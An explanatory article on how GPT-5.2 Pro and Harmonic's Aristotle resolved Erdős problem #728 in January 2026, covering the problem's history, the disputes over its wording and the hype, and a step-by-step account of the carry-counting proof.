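# GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle's solution of Erdős problem #728

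## The event and its background

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory that Paul Erdős and three co-authors published in 1975. It concerns factorials (n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) and asks, roughly, how large a certain gap between the numbers involved can be when one product of factorials divides another. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, settled it with two AI systems. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned this into a proof that a computer can check step by step. Barreto announced a first version on 4 January, and a stronger one followed two days later, after readers had questioned what the problem meant. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan described it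 as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". On the social network Mastodon, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called the result a milestone. It drew attention because a search found no earlier solution, whereas most previous announcements of this kind had ended with someone finding the solution in an old paper.

### Erdős and his questions

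Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, lived out of a suitcase for years, staying with friends and colleagues. He wrote more than a thousand papers and posed thousands of questions, in print and in letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he often promised prize money for solutions, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered hard or important.

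The questions vary widely in importance. One of the famous ones, the unit distance problem of 1946, is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians worked on it for decades before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. Many others are closer to passing remarks. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that, for the most part, a solution to one of these problems need not have broader implications. People rarely submit solutions to the obscure ones to journals.

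Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until a website made them popular. They describe the solutions as straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make exceptions for the unit distance problem and two others, but not for #728. A problem's age is therefore poor evidence of its difficulty, since fifty years may have passed without a serious attempt.

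### Bloom's website and the word "open"

Thomas Bloom, the second of those two authors and a mathematician at the University of Manchester, owns the website, erdosproblems.com. He began it in early 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, mainly for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which everyone had forgotten. Where Erdős had worded a question ambiguously, Bloom also worked out the most sensible version, and this editing turned out to matter a good deal for #728.

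The collection grew quickly. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) counted 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, 685 of which the site listed as open. Quanta Magazine reported that by August 2026 the collection held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

The label "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In their part of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that, in practice, it means roughly that at least one professional has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. It does not imply that anyone has tried to solve the problem.

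In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section under each problem. This forum brought together people who would not otherwise have met. Wouter van Doorn, one of its most active members, works for a customer-service company. In November 2025 he defended an argument about problem #1102 against objections from Tao, who eventually accepted it. Barreto posted the proof of #728 on the forum, and its members were the first to judge it.

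Tao also started a community wiki that records what AI tools have contributed to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* lists several of the warnings he attached to it. The problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Literature searches are incomplete, so a solution that looks new may already be in print. People seldom report failures, so no one can calculate a success rate from the reported successes.

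### Autumn 2025: solutions "found"

The label "open" is unreliable, and this caused a public embarrassment three months before #728 was solved. In October 2025 Sawhney, then at Columbia University, came across problem #339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to have stayed unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney then worked with Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and they used GPT-5 to locate existing solutions to nine more problems and partial results on eleven others.

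Sellke was fairly careful in his own post on X, writing that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that the site "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. In a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said GPT-5 had found references that he personally had not known. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted the post and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

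Some of the criticism was also overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. The cases that Sawhney and Sellke documented in November were harder than that. The paper that settles problem #515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the question. The solution to #1043 is in a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For #750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short missing deduction itself. Several of the people who wrote up these cases work for OpenAI, but anyone can look up the references.

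The same paper contains a warning that bears more directly on #728. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes, and after several false starts the model produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon, whom the model had not mentioned, had published exactly this argument nearly three years earlier. So a solution can come from the literature even when it looks original to the expert who receives it and nobody has asked the model to search.

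The episode led Bloom, Tao and others to start posting on the forum when GPT-5 and similar models had failed to find an existing solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the problem is really unsolved. Problems were also marked solved much faster. By February 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly by finding old papers, according to figures from the wiki reported by Scientific American. The site had recorded 111 such changes from the start of 2024 to August 2025, a period about five times as long.

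Expectations for original work were still modest. In November, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in another part of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues that language models could save a researcher time but were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. By "difficult" he meant a problem that the standard tricks of its field do not solve, so his judgement did not rule out models solving easier problems that nobody had got round to.

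Barreto looked for problems like that. In December he and a friend, Liam Price, started giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's newest model. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem #333, saying that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and no human had solved before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977 paper. Barreto conceded the point, said he had now made this mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. He posted the first proof of #728 ten days later.

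### The software

OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a large language model, on 11 December 2025. Such a model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. GPT-5.2 came in three versions. Instant gives quick answers. Thinking is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem at length before replying. Pro reasons for longer still, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) recommends it for difficult questions where a better answer is worth the wait. Pro was available on some paid ChatGPT plans. Developers could also use it through OpenAI's programming interface, at twelve times the standard model's price for the same amount of text. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems with known answers, Thinking solved 40.3% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 14.6% in the hardest tier, but OpenAI gave no score for Pro.

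Such a model writes proofs in prose, which can read well and still be wrong. A proof assistant addresses that risk. The user writes a statement and its proof in an exact formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The proof assistant used here is Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, does the final checking, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Most users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. The check does not establish whether the Lean statement matches the question people meant to ask.

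Few mathematicians write Lean fluently, and translating an argument into it by hand is slow. Aristotle automates the work. The user supplies a Lean file in which some statements lack proofs, and Aristotle tries to prove them without altering the rest, as *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) describes from a user's perspective. It can work from the statement alone or follow an informal proof. In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team (2025) reported correct formal solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a gold medal. For #728, Aristotle worked from GPT-5.2 Pro's argument and, according to The Decoder, repaired some minor errors in it on its own, so it did slightly more than transcribe the argument.

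### The people

Barreto operated both systems and posted the results. Quanta Magazine describes the project as joint work by Barreto and Price, who studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. Sothanaphan does not name Price in the acknowledgements, but thanks a forum user called Leeham, among others, for discussing the problem.

Once a complete proof existed, other forum members contributed. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own output to get a simpler Lean proof. Sothanaphan, the most prolific commenter on the site, worked with ChatGPT to turn Alexeev's version into a paper that mathematicians could read. The user KoishiChan searched for earlier solutions and found none. KoishiChan had a strong record of finding them for problems that AI had supposedly solved, so this result carries more weight than an ordinary failed search. Bloom, who maintains the problem list, also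 took part. Tao suggested further ideas, found related literature and vouched publicly that the AI systems had worked autonomously.

The number theorist Carl Pomerance was the last to become involved. His 2015 paper on the divisors of the central binomial coefficient (the middle entry in an even-numbered row of Pascal's triangle) uses methods close to those of the machine proof. Forum members wrote to ask him about it. He replied on 11 January that his old argument could probably be adapted to give a similar result, and then wrote a short note adapting it.

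### The claim in parts

In the sentence announcing the milestone, Tao qualified most parts of the headline claim that an AI was the first to solve an Erdős problem by itself. He said the AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt, and "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. As far as anyone knew, the result was not already in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs were.

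Whether #728 has been solved depends on which question counts as #728, because the 1975 wording allows trivial answers that Erdős cannot have wanted. Verification is the firmest part of the claim, though Lean checks only the proof of a formal statement, and people must still compare that statement with the question. Whether the solution was autonomous depends on how much Barreto and the forum contributed between the first prompt and the final file. Pomerance's note makes it much harder to defend the claim that the proof contains a new idea than the claim that nobody had published a solution before. Tao still credits the AI proof with being the first to address #728 explicitly, which he attributes partly to the faulty wording of the original. The claim that #728 was a first depends on all these points, and especially on autonomy, because Sawhney and Sellke had already reported a new result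 on an Erdős problem in November 2025, obtained with GPT-5 and human help.

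## What problem #728 asks, and which version counts

### The question of 1975

Problem #728 comes from near the end of a ten-page paper by Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*. The paper is mostly about which primes divide the central binomial coefficient, (2n)!/(n!)², but it closes with what they called "a few random remarks" about divisibility. In one of these, they take two numbers a and b, both greater than εn, whose sum is greater than n + c log n. Here ε is a positive constant, c is another constant and log is the natural logarithm. They ask whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)!.

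The gap k is a + b − n, so n = 12, a = 8 and b = 6 give a gap of 2. The product 8!·6! = 29,030,400 does not divide 12! = 479,001,600, because the quotient is 16.5. Multiplying 12! by 2! doubles the quotient to 33, so 8!·6! does divide 12!·2!. The problem is whether a!·b! can still divide n!·k! when the gap has to grow with n, at least as fast as a multiple of log n. Log n grows slowly, reaching only 13.8 when n is a million.

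*Problem #728*, a copy of Bloom's web page dated 16 January 2026, gives an equivalent form. Write N for a + b. The binomial coefficient "N choose a" is N!/(a!b!), and "N choose k" is N!/(k!n!), because N − k = n. Dividing "N choose a" by "N choose k" gives n!k!/(a!b!). So the question is whether one entry in row N of Pascal's triangle divides another in the same row. In the example, the entries are 91 and 3003 in row 14, and 3003/91 is again 33.

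### Erdős's bound

The log n in the question comes from an older problem without the extra factor. When a + b = n, the fraction n!/(a!b!) is a binomial coefficient, which is always a whole number, so a!b! divides n!. Erdős proved in 1968 that whenever a!b! divides n!, a + b exceeds n by at most a fixed multiple of log n, written a + b ≤ n + O(log n).

Powers of 2 are enough to prove this, as Bloom notes on his page for the neighbouring *Problem #729*. The p-adic valuation of a number, written ν_p, is the exponent of the prime p in its factorisation, so ν_2(12) = 2 because 12 = 2²·3. One number divides another exactly when its valuation is no larger for every prime. For factorials, Legendre's formula gives the valuation directly:

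ν_p(n!) = ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + …

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula counts the multiples of p up to n, then counts the multiples of p² once more because they contribute a second factor, and so on. With p = 2, it gives 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 for 12!, 7 for 8! and 4 for 6!. So 8!·6! has eleven factors of 2 but 12! has only ten, which explains the half in 16.5. Multiplying 12! by the extra 2! supplies the missing factor.

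For the prime 2 the sum simplifies to ν_2(n!) = n − s(n), where s(n) is the number of 1s when n is written in binary. If a!b! divides n!, then

(a − s(a)) + (b − s(b)) ≤ n − s(n),

and so a + b − n is at most s(a) + s(b) − s(n). Neither a nor b can be larger than n here, and a number up to n has at most log₂(n + 1) binary 1s. The gap is therefore less than 2 log₂(n + 1), or roughly 2.9 log n. For n equal to a million it has to be below 40.

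This argument no longer works with the extra factor k!, which contributes k − s(k) more factors of 2. Since a + b = n + k, these terms cancel from the two sides, leaving the condition s(n) + s(k) ≤ s(a) + s(b). This condition involves only binary digits and does not force the gap to be small. The same cancellation happens for every other prime p, with digit sums in base p. So it was natural to ask whether gaps that Erdős had ruled out for n! alone become possible for n!k!.

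### Trivial solutions

Taken literally, the question is easy, and the answer is yes. If a = b = n, then a!b! and n!k! both equal (n!)², and the gap is n, which exceeds any fixed multiple of log n for large enough n.

Bloom's page lists another family, with b = n − 1 and a any large divisor of n. Here the quotient n!k!/(a!b!) equals n/a, which is a whole number because a divides n. When n = 6, a = 3 and b = 5, the quotient is 6!·2!/(3!·5!) = 1440/720 = 2. The gap is always a − 1, so it is 499,999 when n is a million and a is half a million.

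The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, noticed solutions in which a and b are very large. Each uses a number w and the product B = (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + w + 1), with a = n + w + 1 and b = B − 1. Then a! is n!·B, so a!b! is n!·B·(B − 1)!, which equals n!·B!. The gap a + b − n is B + w, and n!·B! divides n!·(B + w)!. For example, if n = 10 and w = 1, then B is 11·12 = 132, which gives a = 12, b = 131 and a gap of 133. Any large enough w meets the conditions on Bloom's page, which are that w is at least C log n and at least εn.

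Pascal's triangle shows why these solutions are uninteresting. With a = b = n, the two entries are the same. With b = n − 1, they are neighbours, such as 28 and 56 in row 8. The AlphaProof example compares entries 10 and 12 of row 143. None of these solutions requires knowing how primes are distributed among the factors.

Bloom concluded that the four authors must have intended a further condition, such as a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n. This removes all three families. It excludes a = n directly, b = n − 1 once n > 1/ε, and the AlphaProof family because a is larger than n there. It also keeps the two entries of Pascal's triangle at least εn positions apart, because their positions, k and a, differ by n − b.

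Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in the company's collection of conjectures in Lean, repairs the statement differently. It requires the gap to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for two constants C < C′, which rules out gaps comparable to n. Because a is greater than εn, the upper limit on the gap also keeps b below about (1 − ε)n, so Bloom's condition follows almost automatically.

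Readers in a Hacker News discussion that cod1r started disagreed about whether Erdős and his co-authors meant something like this. One wrote that nobody could know what Erdős intended unless someone had asked him. Another replied that Erdős had worked on non-trivial cases and could not have missed the trivial solutions. The 1975 wording offers some evidence. It requires a and b to be greater than εn, which has a clear purpose if the gap is only about log n in size. The requirement then rules out taking b = n and letting a equal the gap, which would otherwise work because a!n! divides n!a! for any a. Together, the requirement and a gap of that size exclude every trivial solution described above. Erdős and his co-authors probably pictured a gap slightly above c log n and forgot to say that it should not be much larger.

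### Small constants and large ones

Even with an upper limit on a and b, the problem still depends on the constant C in front of log n. Bloom's page opens "Let C>0 and ε>0 be sufficiently small", where "sufficiently small" could apply to both constants or only to ε. The original question is only whether solutions can exist, and it includes neither that phrase nor the requirement that there be infinitely many.

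If a small C is enough, the 1975 paper already contains the answer, one paragraph before the question. Erdős and colleagues state there that, for some positive c, the fraction (2n)!/(n![n + c log n]!) is a whole number for almost all n (all n outside a set of density 0), where the square brackets round to a whole number. With 2n in the role of n, b = n and a = [n + c log n], both a and b are close to half of 2n, as the clarified conditions require, and the gap is about c log n. The product a!b! already divides (2n)!, so it also divides (2n)!k!. Bloom's page for *Problem #727* records a similar family from the same paper, in which (n + k)!(n + 1)! divides (2n)! whenever k is below a small multiple of log n.

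A question about small C would therefore have been pointless, and the extra factor k! would have been unnecessary. The passage makes better sense if c is large. Just before posing the problem, the authors recall that n!/(a!b!) cannot be a whole number when a + b is greater than n + c log n, and they use the same letter c in the new question. On that reading, they were asking about gaps beyond Erdős's limit, where a!b! cannot divide n! and divisibility is possible only with the extra factor. By the calculation with powers of 2, every C from about 2.9 upwards puts the gap beyond that limit. For n equal to a million, C = 3 requires a gap of at least 42.

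Google DeepMind adopts this interpretation, with ε small but C and C′ arbitrary. The clarified problem is whether, for every constant C, a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap a + b − n exceeds C log n.

### What the two January proofs established

The proof that Barreto announced on 4 January settled one version of the question. Sothanaphan describes the website's statement at that time as vague and says it was unclear whether this version was the intended one. The Decoder calls it a tightened version of the problem. Neither account states the theorem. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that the forum had meanwhile identified as the real problem. The most likely explanation is that the first proof covered only small values of C, which the website's wording allowed. That would also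 explain why the forum's members agreed to treat the proof as a partial result, since a theorem for small C alone would have added little to what Erdős and his co-authors had written in 1975.

The theorem of 6 January leaves much less room for argument. In Sothanaphan's formulation, fix any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) for which

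- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n,
- a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and
- the gap a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The range for ε is as wide as possible, since with ε = 1/2 neither a nor b could exceed n/2 and there would be no gap. In the proof's solutions, b is exactly n/2 and a is n/2 plus the gap. As n grows, a/n approaches 1/2, so both a and b are far from the extremes where the trivial solutions are.

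This theorem implies a positive answer to every version discussed so far: the literal 1975 question, the website's wording with small or arbitrary C, the version with Bloom's upper limit, and Google DeepMind's two-sided window. So the uncertainty about what Erdős meant has little bearing on whether #728 is solved. It matters more for how impressive the solution is, because the easiest versions need no new proof. Bloom writes on his page that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

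Sothanaphan introduces #728 more broadly, as the question of how large the gap can be. The theorem partly answers that question, because it gives only a lower bound. Tao pointed out that the same argument yields gaps larger than any multiple of log n. The 1975 authors, however, asked only about c log n.

People settled the exact statement after an AI had already submitted a proof, but their change made that proof insufficient. If the forum had wanted to credit the AI with a success, it could have accepted the version of 4 January.

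### How long the problem had been open

Commentators have given very different figures for how long problem #728 had been open. It could be described as "open since 1975", but Tao called Erdős's statement "misformulated" and said that people had reconstructed the intended problem only in the last few months. Zeyu Zheng said that the corrected statement had been open for about a day.

The two estimates probably refer to different stages of the repair. The first stage appears on Bloom's page, which remarks on very large a and b and suggests that a and b should be at most (1 − ε)n. Tao's "last few months" fits this stage well, since the forum had existed only since August 2025. In the second stage, the forum agreed that the first proof was partial and that a full solution had to do more. By Sothanaphan's chronology, this happened between Barreto's announcement on 4 January and his new request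 to GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January, and the formal proof followed on 6 January. Zheng's figure of about a day is therefore defensible for the final statement, but it leaves out the earlier work that removed the trivial solutions.

Bloom did not rewrite the headline question even then. In the copy of 16 January, ten days after the full solution, the question still has no upper limit on a and b, so a = b = n answers it in one line. The corrections are in the comments below. Google DeepMind's entry also includes a warning that the website displays a simpler, trivial version.

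The question as printed in 1975 was never mathematically open, because it has a trivial answer. The version with small C was not open either, since it follows from a result in the same paper. No solution addressed to the version with large C is known from before January 2026, although an attentive reader could have recovered that version from the surrounding paragraph at any time. It is fair to say that Erdős and his co-authors raised this problem in 1975, but not that it then withstood fifty years of attempts to solve it. Tao partly attributes the lack of earlier work to the faulty wording, which gave a mathematician who noticed the trivial answer little reason to continue.

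## How the proof works

The theorem of 6 January is that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many solutions (a, b, n) with a gap k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof uses a counting argument and does not produce an explicit triple. Among the whole numbers of a given large size, those that fail to give a solution are too few to fill the range, so at least one number gives a solution.

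The steps and constants below come from Sothanaphan, who worked from Alexeev's simplified Lean proof. Machines had rewritten GPT-5.2 Pro's prose argument twice to produce that Lean proof, and the prose argument may have used different constants or divided the proof into different steps.

### From factorials to binomial coefficients

The proof considers only triples of a special form. For a whole number m, put

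n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

Then a + b − n equals k, and a and b are both close to n/2. The remaining step is to show that (m + k)!·m! divides (2m)!·k!.

Write C(x, y) for the binomial coefficient "x choose y". Then

(2m)!k! / ((m + k)!m!) = C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k),

as one can check by writing out the factorials on the right and cancelling an m!. So the problem is to find numbers m for which C(m + k, k) divides the central binomial coefficient C(2m, m), with k close to a chosen multiple of log m. Since the size of m fixes k, the only freedom left is which m of that size to take.

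The prime 2 helps show why this should be possible. For the original four factorials, the condition at 2 is s(n) + s(k) ≤ s(a) + s(b), where s counts binary 1s. Doubling a number adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, so s(2m) = s(m) and the condition becomes s(k) ≤ s(m + k). If m is slightly above 10¹⁰⁰ and k is 230 (log 10¹⁰⁰ rounded down), then k has eight binary digits, while m + k has more than 330, of which typically about half are 1s. Almost every m of this size therefore satisfies the condition at 2. The hard part is finding an m that also satisfies the conditions at all the other primes.

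### Kummer's theorem on carries

Comparing the two binomial coefficients one prime at a time requires knowing how many times each prime p divides C(2m, m). Ernst Kummer showed in 1852 that this equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p.

Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, derives this from Legendre's formula. Applying the formula to (2m)! and twice to m! gives

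ν_p(C(2m, m)) = (⌊2m/p⌋ − 2⌊m/p⌋) + (⌊2m/p²⌋ − 2⌊m/p²⌋) + …

Each bracketed difference is either 0 or 1. The one with pʲ is 1 exactly when m leaves a remainder of at least pʲ/2 on division by pʲ. That remainder is the number formed by the last j digits of m in base p. If it is at least pʲ/2, doubling it gives at least pʲ, which needs more than j digits, so a 1 is carried into the next column. In decimal, for example, doubling a number carries a 1 into the hundreds column exactly when its last two digits are 50 or more. Each difference is therefore 1 when there is a carry at a particular place and 0 otherwise, so their sum is the total number of carries. Kummer's theorem covers every binomial coefficient C(x + y, y), counting the carries when x and y are added in base p, but the proof mainly needs the case of doubling.

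The theorem turns a question about factorials into one about digits. A digit of m is large if it is at least p/2. A large digit always causes a carry, whether or not one arrives from the column to its right, so the number of carries, written κ_p, is at least the number of large digits. It can be higher when p is odd, because a digit equal to (p − 1)/2 also causes a carry if one arrives from the right. The proof does not use these extra carries.

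### What the factor k! contributes

The other binomial coefficient is

C(m + k, k) = (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) / k!.

For a prime p, the number of factors of p in C(m + k, k) is the number in the product (m + 1)⋯(m + k) minus the number in k!. Let V_p be the largest number of factors of p in any one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. The key lemma is that C(m + k, k) has at most V_p factors of p.

Pomerance (2026) gives a short proof in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. It starts by setting aside the member of the block divisible by the highest power of p. Among any k consecutive numbers, at most ⌈k/pʲ⌉ are multiples of pʲ, where the brackets mean rounding up. For each j up to V_p, the number set aside is one of these multiples, so at most ⌈k/pʲ⌉ − 1 of them remain, which is no more than ⌊k/pʲ⌋. Summing over j, the remaining members contain at most ⌊k/p⌋ + ⌊k/p²⌋ + … factors of p. By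 Legendre's formula, this sum is the number of factors of p in k!. Dividing by k! therefore removes at least as many factors of p as the remaining members supply, leaving at most V_p.

As an example, take m = 1000, k = 10 and p = 2. The even numbers from 1002 to 1010 contain 1, 2, 1, 4 and 1 factors of 2, nine in all, and 10! contains eight. So C(1010, 10) has one factor of 2. The lemma's upper bound is four, because 1008 is a multiple of 16.

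The extra factor in Erdős's question, k!, has its effect in this lemma. Without it, a!b! would have to divide n! alone, so C(2m, m) would have to be a multiple of (m + 1)…(m + k). That product is a multiple of k!, so it contains at least k − s(k) factors of 2, which is nearly k. C(2m, m) contains one factor of 2 for each carry when m is doubled in base 2, and there is one carry for each binary 1 in m. A typical m has about half of log₂ m of these, or 0.72 log m, so the gap could reach about 0.72 log m and no more. Sothanaphan proves that beyond this point the divisibility fails for a set of m with asymptotic density 1, meaning that the share of such m among the numbers up to x tends to 100% as x grows. With k! included, the length of the block matters only through V_p, which is usually close to log k/log p and so far smaller than k.

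It is now enough to find an m with V_p ≤ κ_p for every prime p, meaning that the exponent of the highest power of p in the block is at most the number of carries.

### Two small cases

With m = 5 and k = 2, the triple is n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, and the two binomial coefficients are C(7, 2) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252. The block consists of 6 and 7, so the primes to check are 2, 3 and 7, and V_p is 1 for each.

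In base 2, 5 is 101, and doubling it causes two carries, one from each 1. In base 3, 5 is 12. Doubling the 2 gives 4, which leaves 1 and carries 1, and the next column is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which carries again. In base 7, 5 is a single digit, and 5 + 5 = 10 causes one carry. By Kummer's theorem, 252 has two factors of 2, two of 3 and one of 7, which matches the factorization 252 = 2²·3²·7. All three bases have enough carries for 21 to divide 252, and the quotient is 12.

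The divisibility fails if 5 is replaced by 4. Then n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the binomial coefficients are C(6, 2) = 15 and C(8, 4) = 70, and the block consists of 5 and 6. Adding 4 + 4 in base 5 produces a carry, so 5 divides 70. The base-3 form of 4 is 11, and doubling it gives 22 without a carry, so 3 does not divide 70. But 3 divides 6, and the factor 2! cannot cancel it, so 3 divides 15. Thus V_3 = 1 is greater than κ_3 = 0, and 15 does not divide 70.

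### Primes above 2k

A general proof has to deal with every prime, but the inequality V_p ≤ κ_p holds for every m when p is greater than 2k.

Suppose that pᴶ divides m + i, where i is between 1 and k. Then m is i less than a multiple of pᴶ, so its last J digits in base p are those of pᴶ − i. The last digit is p − i, and the J − 1 digits before it are all p − 1, just as 5000 − 2 ends in 998 in decimal. Since i is at most k, which is less than p/2, all J digits are greater than p/2. Doubling m therefore produces at least J carries, enough to match the power of p that divides m + i.

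For example, when k = 2, p = 7 and m = 47, the block contains 49 = 7². In base 7, 47 is written as 65, and both digits cause a carry. The prime 7 worked the same way for m = 5, where the block contained 7 itself.

The argument fails when p is 2k or less, because i may then be more than p/2, which makes the last digit p − i too small to cause a carry. This happened with m = 4 and p = 3, where the member of the block divisible by 3 was m + 2, so the last digit of m in base 3 was 3 − 2 = 1.

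### Primes up to 2k

Only the primes up to 2k are left. Since k is about log m, there are few of them (88 when k is 230). Some values of m can fail for these primes, so the proof has to choose m carefully.

Let M be a large number, c a constant between C₁ and C₂, and k the value of c log M rounded down. The goal is to find an m between M and 2M that meets two requirements for every prime p ≤ 2k. First, m must have many large digits in base p, so that doubling it produces many carries. Second, no member of the block may be divisible by an exceptionally high power of p, which Sothanaphan calls a spike.

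The requirement on digits applies only to the last L digits of m, where L is 0.9 log M/log p rounded down, so pᴸ is at most M^0.9. If all digits from 0 to p − 1 are equally common, the share of large ones is 1/2 for p = 2 and (p − 1)/(2p) for odd p. The share is lowest for p = 3, where only the digit 2 is large and the share is 1/3. Multiplying the share by L gives μ, the expected number of large digits. At least μ/2 of these L digits must be large.

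For spikes, let pᴶ be the highest power of p that does not exceed k. Any k consecutive numbers include a multiple of pᴶ, so V_p is always at least J. The proof requires V_p to stay below J + t, where t is 10 log log M rounded up.

If μ/2 is at least J + t, an m that meets both requirements satisfies

V_p < J + t ≤ μ/2 ≤ number of large digits ≤ κ_p,

which is more than enough for the prime p. The condition μ/2 ≥ J + t does not depend on which m one picks. It holds once M is large enough, for reasons that have to do only with how fast logarithms grow.

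### Counting the failures

The proof must still show that a single m can meet both requirements for all primes up to 2k. It does this by bounding the number of m between M and 2M that fail either requirement for at least one of these primes.

The last L base-p digits of m depend only on its remainder on division by pᴸ, and each combination of digits occurs exactly once across the pᴸ possible remainders. Picking a remainder at random is therefore the same as rolling a fair p-sided die L times. This is a way of counting remainders, so it needs no unproved assumption about the randomness of numbers.

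The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate in probability, limits how often a sum of independent trials falls far below its average. When the trials are identical and the average number of successes is μ, the chance of at most μ/2 successes is no more than e^(−μ/8). For 100 tosses of a fair coin, this gives a bound of about 1 in 500 on the chance of 25 or fewer heads. The true chance is below one in a million, so the bound is crude, but it shrinks exponentially as μ grows, which is what matters here.

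To pass from remainders to actual numbers, divide the interval from M to 2M into classes according to the remainder on division by some Q. Each class has at most (M + 1)/Q + 2 members in the interval. With Q = pᴸ, the number of m that have too few large digits is at most

(M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 2pᴸ.

The term 2pᴸ is an error from the ends of the interval, and it is at most 2M^0.9. The proof keeps the error this small by ignoring the leading digits of m. If it used them, pᴸ would be about as large as M, and the error would be larger than the count. The leading digits are also not evenly distributed, because m has to lie between M and 2M.

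Spikes are easier to count. If there is a spike at p, then p^(J+t) divides m + i for some i from 1 to k, so m belongs to one of k residue classes modulo p^(J+t). These classes contain at most k((M + 1)/p^(J+t) + 2) numbers between M and 2M. Because k is smaller than p^(J+1), this bound is less than (M + 1)p^(1−t) + 2k. Each extra unit of allowance divides the main term, (M + 1)p^(1−t), by p.

The last step is the union bound: the number of m that fail at least one test is no more than the sum of the numbers that fail each test. If 3% of candidates fail one exam and 2% fail another, at most 5% fail either. There are fewer than 2k primes to add up, so the totals are at most

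- 2k(M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 4kM^0.9 for too few large digits, with μ taken at its smallest over these primes, and
- 2k(M + 1)2^(1−t) + 4k² for spikes.

For large M, each total is less than a third of M + 1. The interval from M to 2M contains M + 1 whole numbers, so some m in it passes every test. For this m, V_p ≤ κ_p holds at every prime, so C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), and therefore a!b! divides n!k!.

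Since n = 2m lies between 2M and 4M, log n differs from log M by less than 1.4, and k/log n approaches c as M grows. Once M is large enough, the gap k therefore lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Repeating the argument for larger and larger M gives infinitely many triples.

The count proves more than is needed for the theorem. As M grows, both totals become a vanishing fraction of M, so almost every m of the right size gives a solution, and picking one at random will probably work.

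This abundance also makes the union bound sufficient. The digits of a number in base 3 look unrelated to its digits in base 5, but mathematicians find it very hard to prove anything that relies on their being independent. This is the obstacle in a problem that Pomerance describes. Ronald Graham offered $1,000 to anyone who could settle whether there are infinitely many m for which C(2m, m) has no factor in common with 105 = 3·5·7. By Kummer's theorem, such an m must double without a single carry in bases 3, 5 and 7, as 10 does. Doubling without a carry is rare in each base, and knowing how rare does not show that it happens in all three at once. In #728, the rare event is failure. If the failures for all primes together make up less than the whole interval, a success must exist, however the digits in different bases are related.

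### How large M has to be

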